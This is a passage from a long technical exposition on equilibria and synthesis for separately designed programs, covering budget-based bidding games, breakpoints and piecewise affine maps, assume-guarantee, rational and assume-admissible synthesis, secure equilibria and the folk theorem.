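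Two well-designed players can both beat their best guarantees only if their interests partly agree. The students in the newspaper game both want the library to buy something every week, so both can gain from not being enemies. Suppose they use budget strategies with α = 1/10 and aim for their best guarantees, 0.35 per step for Blue and 0.1 for Orange. Blue's strengths are then 1.3 in the first auction and 1.25 in the second, and Orange's are 0.2 and 1.5.

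Almagor and colleagues assume that the players don't bid where both want the same move. The students would then bid only on whether to buy the *Times*, and would take turns winning. One *Times* and one *Journal* together take five steps and give Blue 3 units and Orange 2, so Blue averages 0.6 per step and Orange 0.4.

But two programs written separately have no information that they agree about the *Journal*, so they would probably bid in the second auction as well. Blue ends up with between 11% and 21% of the money. Whenever Orange wins the first auction, it also wins the second, and pays Blue almost a tenth of its budget to choose a newspaper that Blue would have chosen anyway. That payment is enough for Blue to win the next six issues of the *Times*.

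The library therefore buys six issues of the *Times* for every *Journal*. Blue averages 13/15, or about 0.87, and Orange 2/15, or about 0.13. The students still share 1 unit per step, but Orange gets hardly more than its guarantee. The block strategy avoids this problem because money that changes hands in the second auction doesn't affect later bids.

### Breakpoints

In the table of budgets, Player 1's budget approaches 2/3 and 1/3 but never reaches either. No budget comes up twice, so a proof that the play repeats can't rely on a budget recurring. Almagor and colleagues use ranges of budgets instead.

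A breakpoint is a budget at which the course of play changes, either in the next auction or in a later one. When α₁ is 1/2 and α₂ is 1/4, Player 1 wins the next auction if it has at least 1/3, so 1/3 is a breakpoint. Any budget that leads to 1/3 is also a breakpoint, because a slightly different budget can lead to the other side of 1/3. Player 1 reaches 1/3 by losing with 1/9 or winning with 2/3, so both are breakpoints. No budget leads to 1/9 or 2/3, so there are no others.

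| Player 1's budget | Winner | Player 1's next budget |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Player 2 | From 1/4 to 1/3 |
| From 1/9 to 1/3 | Player 2 | From 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | Player 1 | From 1/6 to 1/3 |
| 2/3 or more | Player 1 | From 1/3 to 1/2 |

Every range leads into a single other range. After at most one auction, the budget moves back and forth between the two middle ranges, so the winners alternate from then on.

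The same reasoning works whenever the list of breakpoints is finite. The breakpoints divide the possible budgets into finitely many ranges. The next auction takes all budgets in one range to the same next range, because otherwise some budget inside the range would lead to a breakpoint and would be a breakpoint itself. Since there are finitely many ranges, their sequence eventually repeats. The token follows the same path for every budget in a range, so its path repeats too.

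Almagor and colleagues prove that the list is always finite in a repeated auction. They work backwards from the dividing line *τ*. Undoing a loss gives a lower budget and undoing a win gives a higher one, so at most one breakpoint on each side leads directly to *τ*. The lower one is too low to be what Player 1 has left after a win, so it can only follow a loss from a still lower budget, and a few more steps back the budget would have to be negative. On the higher side, the budgets soon exceed 1. The list gets longer as the fractions get smaller, but slowly enough for a computer to handle easily. If both players bid a tenth of their budgets, there are 13 breakpoints.

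### Larger trees

When a round can include several auctions, the rule for the next budget is still made up of straight pieces, each covering a range of budgets that lead to the same leaf. But more than one piece may now lead to the same breakpoint, and working backwards no longer necessarily takes the budgets out of range. Almagor and colleagues write that a proof for larger trees is "currently out of reach".

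The method can still work. The computer adds breakpoints until it finds no new ones, and then it can calculate the exact payoffs. But if the list of breakpoints never ends, the computer runs forever, and nobody knows a general way to tell in advance whether this will happen.

We have some reason to expect most games to settle into a cycle. Every piece of the rule is a contraction, so two budgets that lead to the same leaf are closer together after the round than before it. Nogueira (2014), in *Piecewise contractions defined by iterated function systems*, proved that if we fix the contractions and choose the boundaries between them at random, the process settles into a cycle with probability 1. In a bidding game, the designers' choices determine those boundaries, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a cycle in any particular game. *Dynamics of piecewise contractions of the interval* (2012) mentions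 examples with only two pieces that have no cycle.

The newspaper game with both auctions has exceptions of this kind. The library buys six issues of the *Times* for every *Journal* if both students use α = 1/10, and eight or nine if they use α = 1/100. The proportion of weeks with the *Times* changes continuously with α, so it must be irrational for some values in between. For those α, the order of the newspapers never repeats, as when the students used block strategies with different values of *z*, but the long-run averages still exist. Nogueira's theorem suggests that such values are rare, but a theorem about all larger trees would have to allow for them.

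### How irregular a simple rule can be

Rules made of straight pieces can behave much worse when some pieces stretch distances instead of shrinking them. The advertising auction turns into an example if only one of the players is cautious. Suppose an advertiser always bids half its budget, and a rival that wins ties knows this. The rival matches the bid whenever it can afford to and otherwise bids nothing. The advertiser's budget then changes as follows:

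- If *x* is at most 2/3, the rival wins, and the advertiser's budget becomes 3*x*/2.
- If *x* is more than 2/3, the advertiser wins, and its budget becomes *x*/2.

After the first few auctions, the budget always lies between 1/3 and 1. If the order of winners repeated in a cycle of *a* losses and *b* wins, each cycle would multiply the budget by 3^*a*/2^(*a* + *b*). This factor can't equal 1, because no power of 3 is a power of 2, so the budget would eventually leave that range. The order of winners therefore never repeats. The advertiser wins 36.9% of the auctions, exactly its guarantee.

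Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023), in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*, discuss rules of this type, called piecewise affine maps. They credit Boshernitzan with showing that a map built entirely from rational numbers can produce a sequence that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. We can still calculate long-run averages for the rival's map, because on a logarithmic scale it moves the budget a fixed distance around a circle.

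For some two-dimensional maps, no general method of prediction exists. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) proved that two-dimensional maps made of linear pieces can carry out any computation. Roughly, the digits of one coordinate can store the tape to the left of a Turing machine's reading head, and the digits of the other can store the tape to the right. Moving the head shifts the digits, which takes only multiplication, division and addition. The leading digits determine which piece of the map applies.

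The reachability question is whether a given starting point ever arrives at a given target. For these maps, an algorithm that always answered it correctly could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Reachability is therefore undecidable in two dimensions. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that piecewise affine maps are no easier than computable maps in general, as far as computability is concerned.

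Engineers face the same difficulty in deciding whether a system always settles to a single resting point. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) cites earlier results that this is undecidable for piecewise affine maps in two dimensions if the map can jump where pieces meet, and in three dimensions even if it can't. The paper extends the result to model predictive control, a common method in which a controller makes a new plan at every step.

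Two bidders have only one independent budget, so their map is one-dimensional, and with three bidders it would be two-dimensional. The extra dimension doesn't make the meeting of three cautious bidders undecidable, because storing digits in this way requires pieces of the map that stretch distances, and the budget strategies studied so far only shrink them. The undecidability results also concern whole classes of maps, so a particular pair of programs may still be easy to analyse.

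In one dimension, researchers have solved the reachability question only for some classes of maps. If the map has a single piece, an algorithm exists in any number of dimensions. *Reachability problems for PAMs* (2015) solved two classes of one-dimensional maps with methods from number theory. Ghahremani and colleagues added all maps with two pieces that never send different points to the same place. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) still described the general one-dimensional question as open, even for two pieces. The question amounts to asking whether a short program ever stops if it only compares a number with a constant, multiplies the number, adds to it and repeats.

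Open questions of this kind may be solved soon. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in the release, including Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. No solution to the one-dimensional reachability question was publicly known by early December 2026.

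## Software components built against a hostile environment

The designers of the bidding programs had to find good strategies themselves, but in reactive synthesis an algorithm writes the program. The designer supplies a specification, a list of requirements such as "every request gets an answer" or "the two valves are never open at once". The algorithm either produces a program that meets the specification or reports that none exists. The logician Alonzo Church first posed this problem, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner started the modern approach to it (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, *Rational Synthesis*, 2009).

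A reactive program runs forever. At each step it reads inputs, such as requests from other programs, and sets outputs, such as grants. As with the dam controller, the algorithm treats this as a game on a graph, in which a hostile environment chooses the inputs and the program sets the outputs. A winning strategy is a program that meets the specification whatever inputs arrive.

The environment often consists of other programs with their own specifications. Worst-case design may then produce no program for a task that the components could easily do together, or it may produce a program that keeps the others from meeting their specifications.

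### Two processes and one printer

Suppose two processes on a computer share a printer that only one of them may use at a time. Programmers call the part of a process that uses such a resource its critical section. Each process has to meet two requirements:

- The two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time.
- If the process asks to enter its critical section, it eventually gets in.

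A scheduler decides which process runs next. It may choose any order as long as both processes keep getting turns.

Chatterjee and Henzinger studied this problem in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007), starting from two unfinished programs. To ask for entry, a process raises a flag and sets a shared variable, *turn*, to the other process's number. It then waits as long as a condition holds. The algorithm has to choose this condition from eight candidates for each process.

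Under worst-case design, neither process has a solution. If process 1 never enters its critical section, it violates the second requirement. If it does enter, the scheduler can give a hostile process 2 enough turns to enter its own, which violates the first. Process 1 controls only its own waiting, so no wait condition it uses can keep process 2 out.

Two processes designed together can easily succeed. For example, each can set *turn* to the other's number and then wait, process 1 while *turn* is 2 and process 2 while *turn* is 1. Each gets access once the other has requested it, so they alternate forever. But if process 2 prints one document and never requests access again, process 1 eventually waits forever. Process 2 still meets its specification, which doesn't require it to keep making requests.

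### Winning by breaking the assumption

Designers usually deal with an impossible specification by adding an assumption about the environment. The program then has to meet its guarantee only if the environment keeps the assumption:

assumption → guarantee

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the program also succeeds if the environment breaks the assumption for any reason. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

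One formal example is essentially a server and a client. The server must grant every request in the next step, but it may assume that the client makes infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before getting a grant. A server that never grants anything meets this specification, because after the first request the client can only ask again too early or never ask again, and either breaks the assumption. The designer wanted protection from badly behaved clients, but the specification also allows a server that forces every client to misbehave.

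In the strike-first version of guard-or-raid, each neighbour raided because guarding was worse against a raid. The server's case is different, because granting every request would be just as safe as doing nothing. But the specification doesn't favour the program that grants every request, and an algorithm that searches for small programs may well return the one that does nothing.

Bloem and colleagues describe the problem with tables of how desirable each outcome is. Only the order of the numbers matters.

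| Assumption | Guarantee | Value under the implication | Value for cooperating components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Met | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | Met | 1 | 0.75 |
| Kept | Missed | 0 | 0.25 |
| Broken | Missed | 1 | 0 |

The sabotaging server belongs in the last row. It fully satisfies the implication but comes last in the ranking for cooperating components.

Sabotage is only one way a program can meet such a specification and still be useless. An air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time might stop serving any planes once 100 or more arrive, because from then on the implication is true whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues therefore want a program to meet its guarantee when the assumption holds, do as well as it can when the assumption fails, keep trying even when an enemy could stop it, and help the environment keep the assumption. They compared the existing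 remedies and found none that does all of this.

One remedy changes the winning condition so that the program must meet its step-by-step guarantees for at least as long as the environment has kept its step-by-step assumptions. The sabotaging server now fails, because it withholds a grant before the client has done anything wrong. But if the guarantee is only that every request *eventually* gets a grant, the sabotage works again, because the server can delay forever without violating the guarantee at any particular moment.

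Robust synthesis limits how badly a program may fail in proportion to how badly the environment breaks the assumption, for instance by counting the steps in which the program and the environment each go wrong. This would stop the air traffic system from giving up completely. However, most versions still optimise against a hostile environment, so the program may do no better in a friendly one.

Another method is for systems with a human operator, such as an autopilot. The controller compares the environment's behaviour with the strategy a real enemy would use and calls the operator only if they match. Few other designs check whether the expected attack is happening.

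A more direct protection against sabotage is to swap the roles and check that the environment can keep the assumption whatever the program does. The client in the example fails this test, because without grants it can't both keep making requests and avoid repeating one. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, but here a small change to the assumption would satisfy it. The server could assume only that the client never repeats a request early and keeps asking as long as it gets its grants. The client can do this whatever the server does, and a server that grants nothing now fails.

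### Harm as a second priority

A hostile environment would give up anything to make the program fail. A real component is unlikely to break its own specification just to harm another. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, an idea they first published in 2004, therefore put each player's own goal first and harm to the other second. If the payoffs are *v*₁ and *v*₂, Player 1 prefers a new outcome (*v*₁′, *v*₂′) when

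*v*₁′ > *v*₁, or *v*₁′ = *v*₁ and *v*₂′ < *v*₂

Player 2 has the same preference with the roles reversed. A secure equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain, in this sense, by changing only its own strategy. Any change that harms the other player therefore also harms the player who makes it.

An example from Fisman and colleagues shows how this can produce cooperation. Two peers in a file-sharing network each need to succeed in downloading infinitely often. A peer can download only in steps when the other uploads, and it gains nothing from uploading. Suppose both try to download in every step. The table compares three rules for uploading. The row peer's payoff comes first, and 1 means that a peer meets its goal. A tit-for-tat peer uploads in the first step and then copies what the other did in the previous step.

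| | Always upload | Never upload | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always upload** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Never upload** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every program fails against an enemy that never uploads, so the task is impossible under worst-case synthesis. The security level is 0, and a program that never uploads achieves it as well as any other. If both designers choose such a program, neither peer ever downloads a file.

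Two peers that always upload are in a Nash equilibrium, since both already succeed. But the equilibrium isn't secure, because either peer could stop uploading and still download everything it needs. A peer whose second priority is to harm the other would do so.

Two tit-for-tat peers are in a secure equilibrium. A peer that stops uploading soon stops receiving, so to meet its own goal it has to upload infinitely often, and then the other peer meets its goal too. Each peer would harm the other if it could do so without loss to itself, but the threat of retaliation rules that out.

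The threat makes the system somewhat fragile. If one peer misses a single upload, the other skips its next one in response, and from then on each peer uploads in every second step, which is still enough. But if both miss an upload in the same step, each responds by not uploading, and neither ever uploads again. A peer could forgive a fixed number of such failures without losing its protection. If it forgave infinitely often, the other peer could benefit from its uploads without ever uploading anything itself.

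Two peers that never upload are also in a secure equilibrium, so a designer has to know which equilibrium to aim for. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that every two-player game on a graph has a secure equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as any other, for practically any goals that players either meet or miss. An algorithm can find its payoffs in three steps:

1. Find the vertices from which one player can force its own success and the other's failure.
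2. Remove them, because a player who lets the token go there has no protection left.
3. Search the rest of the graph for a path on which both players succeed.

The first step is an ordinary game against an enemy, so designers can use their existing tools for worst-case design. At the remaining vertices, if one player can succeed alone, the other has a strategy that succeeds whenever the first player does. If neither can succeed alone, each can make the other fail. If there is a path on which both succeed, both players follow it, and each retaliates if the other leaves it.

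Sometimes no such path remains. Suppose Player 1 can either end a game immediately, so that neither player succeeds, or pass the move to Player 2. Player 2 then chooses between an ending that satisfies both players and one that satisfies only Player 2. Player 2 chooses the selfish ending because it can harm Player 1 and still meet its own goal. Player 1 fails either way, so it prefers to end the game at once, and both fail even though an ending that satisfies both was two moves away. Retaliation can't help because Player 1 has no moves left when Player 2 chooses.

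*Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin, 2014) extended the idea to numerical payoffs. In its example, Player 1 can end the game with payoffs of 4 each or let Player 2 choose between (4, 3) and (3, 2), where Player 1's payoff is listed first. If Player 2 would choose (4, 3), Player 1 lets Player 2 choose, because this lowers Player 2's payoff without lowering Player 1's. If Player 2 threatens to choose (3, 2), continuing would reduce Player 1's payoff to 3, so Player 1 ends the game and both get 4. The threat may be hard to believe, because carrying it out would give Player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

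Secure equilibria always exist for mean payoffs. Bruyère and colleagues showed how to compute one in pseudo-polynomial time, so the running time may grow with the size of the rewards and not just with their number of digits. With numerical payoffs, though, a player considers harm to the other only when choosing between outcomes that give it the same payoff, so it would still ruin the other for the smallest gain of its own.

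### Components that others can replace

Chatterjee and Henzinger built a design rule on secure equilibria, called assume-guarantee synthesis. It asks for two processes that satisfy three conditions:

- In every run in which process 2's specification holds, process 1's holds too, whatever process 2 does.
- In every run in which process 1's specification holds, process 2's holds too, whatever process 1 does.
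- When the two finished processes run together, both specifications hold.

The first two conditions are implications. The third prevents the coach's trick, because a server that forces its client to fail violates it. Each process may assume that the other will harm it only if the other can still meet its own specification while doing so.

This solves the printer problem. Process 1 no longer has to guard against another process entering at the wrong time, because that process would also break its own specification by doing so. Process 1 only has to make sure that it eventually gets in. Chatterjee and Henzinger checked all eight waiting conditions for process 1 and found that seven fail.

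If process 1 waits while *turn* is 2, for example, process 2 can use the printer once and never request it again. If process 1 waits while process 2's flag is up, the scheduler can let process 1 check the flag only when it is up. In both cases, process 2 meets its own specification and process 1 waits forever.

The condition that works combines these two, so process 1 waits only while process 2's flag is up and *turn* is 2. Process 1 can enter once process 2 either finishes and lowers its flag or requests entry again, which sets *turn* to 1. Process 2 therefore can't keep process 1 out without also staying out itself. With the mirror-image condition for process 2, this is Peterson's protocol, a standard solution to the problem, which the algorithm found from the requirements alone.

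The main practical benefit is that a team can replace one process without touching the other, as long as the new version meets the old specification. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, compared this approach with designing both processes jointly. The jointly designed processes worked, but process 2 relied on process 1 to keep making requests, so a small change to process 1 could make process 2 wait forever. With assume-guarantee synthesis, they later added a requirement to process 2 without changing process 1. The two stages took 74 seconds in total, compared with 263 seconds for synthesising the extended system all at once.

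The same researchers found that the original algorithm could produce processes that read each other's private variables, which real programs usually can't do. If some variables are hidden, no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists, even for simple safety requirements. Their tool therefore looks for solutions that use a limited amount of memory. When every process can read every variable, the algorithm only has to solve a few games in which one team plays against the rest, although the graphs for large programs may be too big to handle.

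Some pairs of specifications have no assume-guarantee solution, even though two suitable processes could meet them. In an example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, one process must switch a signal on infinitely often, but never in two consecutive steps. A second process must repeat the signal one step later, and its own output must never be off for two consecutive steps. Both specifications are met if the first process switches its signal on every second step. But the first specification also allows it to do so every third step, and then the second process can't meet its own. To fix this, the two teams would have to agree to add the missing requirement to the first specification.

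With three or more components, the rule has two versions. The first requires a component to succeed whenever all the others do, and the second whenever at least one of them does. The second gives more protection but is harder to satisfy.

### Suggesting a plan to the others

Often a designer controls only one program and knows what the owners of the others want. Rational synthesis, which Fisman and colleagues introduced, produces a program for the system and a suggested strategy for every other agent. If all the agents follow their suggested strategies, the system meets its specification, and no agent can do better by switching to a different strategy. Fisman and colleagues compare the suggested strategies to a published technical standard, which a programmer has no reason to depart from if they expect everyone else to implement it.

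In the file-sharing network, the designer of one peer can announce that it will play tit for tat. A designer who expects the other peer to pursue its own interests can then count on success, but could guarantee nothing if they expected an enemy.

Rational synthesis also solves the signal problem. The designer suggests that the first process switch its signal on in every second step, and the process's owner has no reason to refuse. But the owner also loses nothing by later installing a version that uses every third step, which makes the second process fail. In general, the system's guarantee no longer holds once another component is replaced, even by one that meets the same specification. A stricter version of the rule helps somewhat by requiring the system to succeed in every equilibrium that the other agents might reach.

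Rational synthesis is at least as hard as synthesis against an enemy, because it includes the case where the only other agent's goal is for the system to fail. That agent would depart from any plan in which the system succeeds if doing so could make the system fail, so the system's program has to be a winning strategy. Synthesis against an enemy already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for requirements in linear temporal logic, the usual language for specifications.

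### Assuming only that the others are sensible

Retaliation makes more sense between companies than between parts of one computer. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) illustrates this with a device driver and an operating system's scheduler, which take turns. The driver can request two tasks. After a request, the scheduler must run task 1 on its first or second turn and task 2 on exactly its second turn, and it can't run both at once. The driver must request each task infinitely often but can't repeat a request until that task has run.

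Neither the scheduler nor the driver can succeed if the other is hostile. The scheduler can make the driver fail by running nothing, and the driver can make the scheduler fail by constantly requesting both tasks. Assume-guarantee synthesis and rational synthesis both accept a solution in which the two take turns. The driver requests task 1 and the scheduler runs it at once, then the driver requests task 2 and the scheduler waits one turn before running it, and the cycle repeats. If either deviates at all, the other sabotages it from then on.

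This behavior would be undesirable in an operating system. Brenguier and colleagues instead assume that the other components are admissible, an assumption that also allowed some of the bidding policies sharing a robot to succeed. Each component must be admissible and must succeed against every admissible strategy of the others.

An admissible driver never repeats a request too early and always makes another request eventually, because otherwise it would lose its chance of success. A simple scheduler can handle all such drivers. If both requests arrive together, it runs task 1 at its first turn and task 2 at its second. Otherwise, it runs each task at its second turn.

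Many other schedulers and drivers satisfy the rule, and any of these schedulers works with any of these drivers. Once the two teams know each other's specifications, they can therefore choose their programs separately, as in worst-case design. If one team switches to another admissible program, the other team's program still meets its specification. Each program must itself be admissible, because two inadmissible programs could each succeed against all admissible partners and still fail together.

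The algorithm labels every vertex for each player according to whether that player can force success, can succeed only with help, or can't succeed. An admissible player never moves the token to a vertex with a worse label for itself. If it needs help, it also can't stay forever in a part of the graph where nobody has a chance to help it. The algorithm then looks for a program that succeeds against every opponent who follows these rules, so the result is still a worst-case design, but against fewer opponents. This takes polynomial time if each player's goal is to visit some set of vertices infinitely often. For more complicated goals about what happens infinitely often, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

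But the assumption is too weak for the file-sharing network. Never uploading is an admissible strategy, because a peer might upload only as long as it receives nothing. Against that peer, never uploading succeeds and a program that starts to upload fails. A designer who assumes only admissibility therefore has to prepare for a peer that never uploads, and no program can succeed against such a peer. Under assume-guarantee synthesis, tit for tat still solves the file-sharing problem.

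### Rules instead of punishments

*Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) keeps the idea of secure equilibrium but removes the retaliation. In its first example, each of two players has to keep visiting a vertex of its own, and each can send the token into a trap where both fail. In a typical secure equilibrium, the players follow a fixed path, and if one leaves it, even by accident, the other sends the token into the trap. But the punishment is unnecessary, because each player can reach its own vertex without help as long as both avoid the trap.

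Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm gives each component a new specification with two parts:

- Keep your own rule, which here is never to move into the trap.
- Meet your original goal as long as the others keep their rules.

Each team can then use ordinary worst-case synthesis to write a program that meets its new specification. Any programs that meet these specifications work together, and every combination is a secure equilibrium. The new specifications also allow every course of events in which all components meet their original goals.

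The second part is an implication, the form that made sabotage possible in the server and client example. It is safe here because the algorithm uses only rules that a component can keep no matter what the others do, so no component can win by forcing another to break its rule.

The method can succeed where the assumption of admissibility fails. In another example, Player 2 can send the token to either of two gates, and Player 1 decides whether to let it through. The first gate leads to an ending that satisfies both players, and the second leads to one that satisfies only Player 2. Player 1 sends the token back from the second gate every time. But because a Player 1 with a different strategy might have opened that gate, an admissible Player 2 may keep trying it forever, in which case both players fail.

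Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm finds the rules for this game in stages. It starts with rules that follow from each player's own goal. Player 1 must never open the second gate, and Player 2 must not wait at the start forever. These rules aren't enough. If Player 1 keeps its rule, Player 2 can use only the first gate, so the algorithm adds a rule that Player 2 must eventually stop trying the second. Each player can then meet its new specification alone.

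For other problems, only assume-admissible synthesis finds a solution. Nayak and Schmuck's general algorithm may also run forever, because each round of new rules can make the graph larger. A simpler version always stops, in exponential time at worst, but misses some solutions. Both versions need the whole graph and every component's goal before the teams can start designing their components separately.

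## Equilibria held in place by threats that are never carried out

Two tit-for-tat peers keep uploading because each would stop if the other did. A similar threat can keep both neighbours guarding in the guard-or-raid game. If they meet only once, a neighbour who knows the other will guard can get 4 instead of 3 by raiding, but if they meet every night, the other can respond on a later night.

### Keeping the peace

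Suppose the neighbours play every night forever and care only about their long-run average payoffs. Each guards every night unless the other raids first, and then raids every night from then on. A neighbour who raids first gets 4 that night. After that, they get 2 on nights when they guard and 0 on nights when they raid, so their average is at most 2. A neighbour who keeps guarding averages 3, so neither gains by changing strategy, and the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium in which the threatened raids never happen.

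Each neighbour has to remember who raided first. If they followed the simpler rule of raiding forever once the other has raided, then after a single raid the victim would retaliate, the raider would treat the retaliation as a new raid, and both would get 0 from then on. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) avoids this with a function that returns no player until someone leaves the plan, and from then on always returns the first player who left. With such a record, the raider goes back to guarding and gets 2 a night, while the victim raids and gets 4.

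A milder threat is enough to keep the peace. If the victim retaliates for just one night after each raid, the raider gets 4 and then at most 2, which averages no more than 3.

But a worst-case designer can't add even this threat and still guarantee the security level. Suppose the other neighbour raids every night, whatever our player does. On nights when our player guards, our player gets 2 and the raider gets 4. On nights when our player also raids, both get 0. Our player's average is therefore half the raider's. To deter this neighbour, our player has to make constant raiding no better than peace, which means holding the raider's average to 3 or less. Our player then averages 1.5 or less, which is below the security level of 2 that always guarding guarantees.

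Caution and deterrence don't conflict in the version where guarding can't stop a raid, because raiding is both the best protection and the punishment. A player who guards until the other raids, and then raids forever, has at most one bad night and gets at least 1 every night after it, so its long-run average is at least the security level of 1. Two players of this type get 3 each, like the neighbours who could watch each other prepare.

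### The folk theorem

The same argument works for any repeated game in which each player's payoff is a long-run average. If a schedule of moves, repeated forever, gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to, the players can make it an equilibrium by agreeing to punish whoever leaves it first. As in a one-shot game, no equilibrium can give a player less than that payoff. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because many of them knew it before anyone published it.

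When two players may randomise, the punishment level equals the security level, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The payoff that a worst-case designer can guarantee is therefore also the lowest payoff the other player can threaten to impose. With three or more players, the punishers may need to coordinate their random choices without the victim's knowledge to push the victim's payoff down to the security level.

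In guard-or-raid, the theorem allows every pair of averages in which each neighbour gets at least 2 and the two together get at most 6. One neighbour may raid every night while the other guards, for averages of 4 and 2. Both may also guard for two nights and raid every third night, averaging 2 each instead of the 3 they would get by always guarding. This is also an equilibrium, because a neighbour who refused to join in the raids would then face raids every night and still average at most 2. A forecast that the neighbours will be in equilibrium therefore puts each one's average anywhere from 2 to 4, which is less precise than the 3 each forecast if both always guard.

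### Which paths are equilibria

On a game graph, the players don't repeat one fixed game, and what they can threaten depends on where the token is. To find out what a player can guarantee, treat all the others as a single hostile coalition, as in the auctions with more than two bidders. *Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) describes how these coalition games reduce an equilibrium problem with *n* players to *n* ordinary two-player games. Let val(*v*) be the highest payoff that the player who moves at *v* can guarantee from there. Brice gives a test that was already common knowledge among specialists. A path is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when

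payoff of player *i* on the path ≥ val(*v*)

for every vertex *v* on the path, where *i* is the player who moves at *v*.

The test applies only when one player moves at each vertex, everyone sees every move, nobody randomises, and payoffs don't depend on any finite beginning of the path. The coalition must also have a strategy that holds the player to exactly val(*v*), not just to amounts arbitrarily close to it. Turn-based mean-payoff games meet all these conditions.

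If a path gives the player who moves at some vertex *v* less than val(*v*), that player can leave the path there and guarantee more, so the path can't come from an equilibrium. If there is no such vertex, the path comes from an equilibrium in which everyone follows it and all the others join forces against the first player who leaves. A player who leaves at *v* then gets at most val(*v*), which is no more than the path would have given.

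For mean payoffs, this leads to an algorithm:

1. Solve the coalition game at every vertex.
2. Choose a minimum payoff for each player from the values at that player's vertices, or no minimum at all.
3. Delete every vertex whose value is higher than the minimum of the player who moves there.
4. Look for a path from the starting vertex through the remaining ones that pays every player at least their minimum. Linear programming can do this, because long-run averages on a path are weighted averages over cycles.
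5. If there is none, go back to step 2 and try other minimums.

In a simple example from Brice, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy may sign a document, and each earns money only if both sign. We can draw this as one of Brice's graphs with three vertices. At *a*, Adélaïde can wait or sign, and signing moves the token to *b*. At *b*, Barthélémy can wait or sign, and signing moves it to *c*, where it stays. Both players get 1 if the token reaches *c* and 0 otherwise. Adélaïde can guarantee only 0 at *a*, because Barthélémy might never sign, but Barthélémy can guarantee 1 at *b* by signing.

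If both minimums are 0, the algorithm deletes *b*, and the only remaining path stays at *a* forever. If Barthélémy's minimum is 1, it deletes nothing, and the only paths that give Barthélémy 1 lead to *c*. The game therefore has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which both sign and one in which Adélaïde never does. A path that stops at *b* fails the test because Barthélémy would rather sign.

*Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe, 2012) gives a four-vertex example that shows how much a threat can change the outcome of a game. Each move has a cost, and the players try to keep their costs low.

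| Move | Who chooses | Price |
|---|---|---|
| *A* to *B* | Player 1 | 1 |
| *A* to *D* | Player 1 | 2 |
| *B* to *A* | Player 2 | 1 |
| *B* to *C* | Player 2 | 1 |
| *C* to *B* | No choice | 3 |
| *D* to *B* | No choice | 3 |

Player 1 wants to get from *A* to *C* for the lowest total price, and Player 2 wants the lowest average price per move. Suppose Player 1 always moves from *A* to *B* and Player 2 always moves from *B* to *C*. Player 1 then pays 2 in total, the lowest possible, and Player 2's average is also 2. As Brihaye and colleagues point out, this isn't an equilibrium, because Player 2 could lower its average to 1 by always moving from *B* back to *A*.

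Player 1 can threaten to go through *D* whenever Player 2 returns to *A*. The loop from *B* through *A* and *D* then costs 6 for three moves, an average of 2, so Player 2 no longer gains by returning. This makes the original path the outcome of an equilibrium, but every other path in this graph is also an equilibrium outcome, because Player 2 can't guarantee an average below 2 and never averages more than 2 on any path, while Player 1 can't guarantee reaching *C*. In one equilibrium, Player 1 takes the detour forever while Player 2 keeps going back to *A*, which is the worst result for both.

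### Cautious agents already follow an equilibrium path

In a turn-based mean-payoff game, every player has a strategy that guarantees the value of whatever vertex the token is at. If all players use such strategies, each gets at least val(*v*) at every vertex *v* where they move, so their joint play passes the test. Agents designed separately for the worst case therefore follow an equilibrium path, even though no designer looked for one.

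The strategies of agents designed for the worst case may not form an equilibrium, because they contain no threats. An agent that learns how the others work may gain by playing differently if the others don't respond. In the newspaper auctions, Blue could raise its average from 0.5 to at least 0.6 by adapting to Orange's program. If Orange's program detected this and started bidding to harm Blue, it could push Blue's average down to about 0.35.

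Adding the threats takes little memory. Brihaye and colleagues prove that for many kinds of goals, including mean payoffs, some equilibrium requires only *k* simple strategies from each of *k* players. Each player follows one strategy while everyone complies and has another for punishing each of the other players. None of these strategies uses the history, so a player only needs to remember whether someone has deviated, and who. An earlier construction for players who want to reach a target quickly needed exponentially more memory. The same kind of threat works in multi-player auctions with whole coins, where Avni and Murra prove that an equilibrium without randomising always exists if each player either reaches its goal or misses it.

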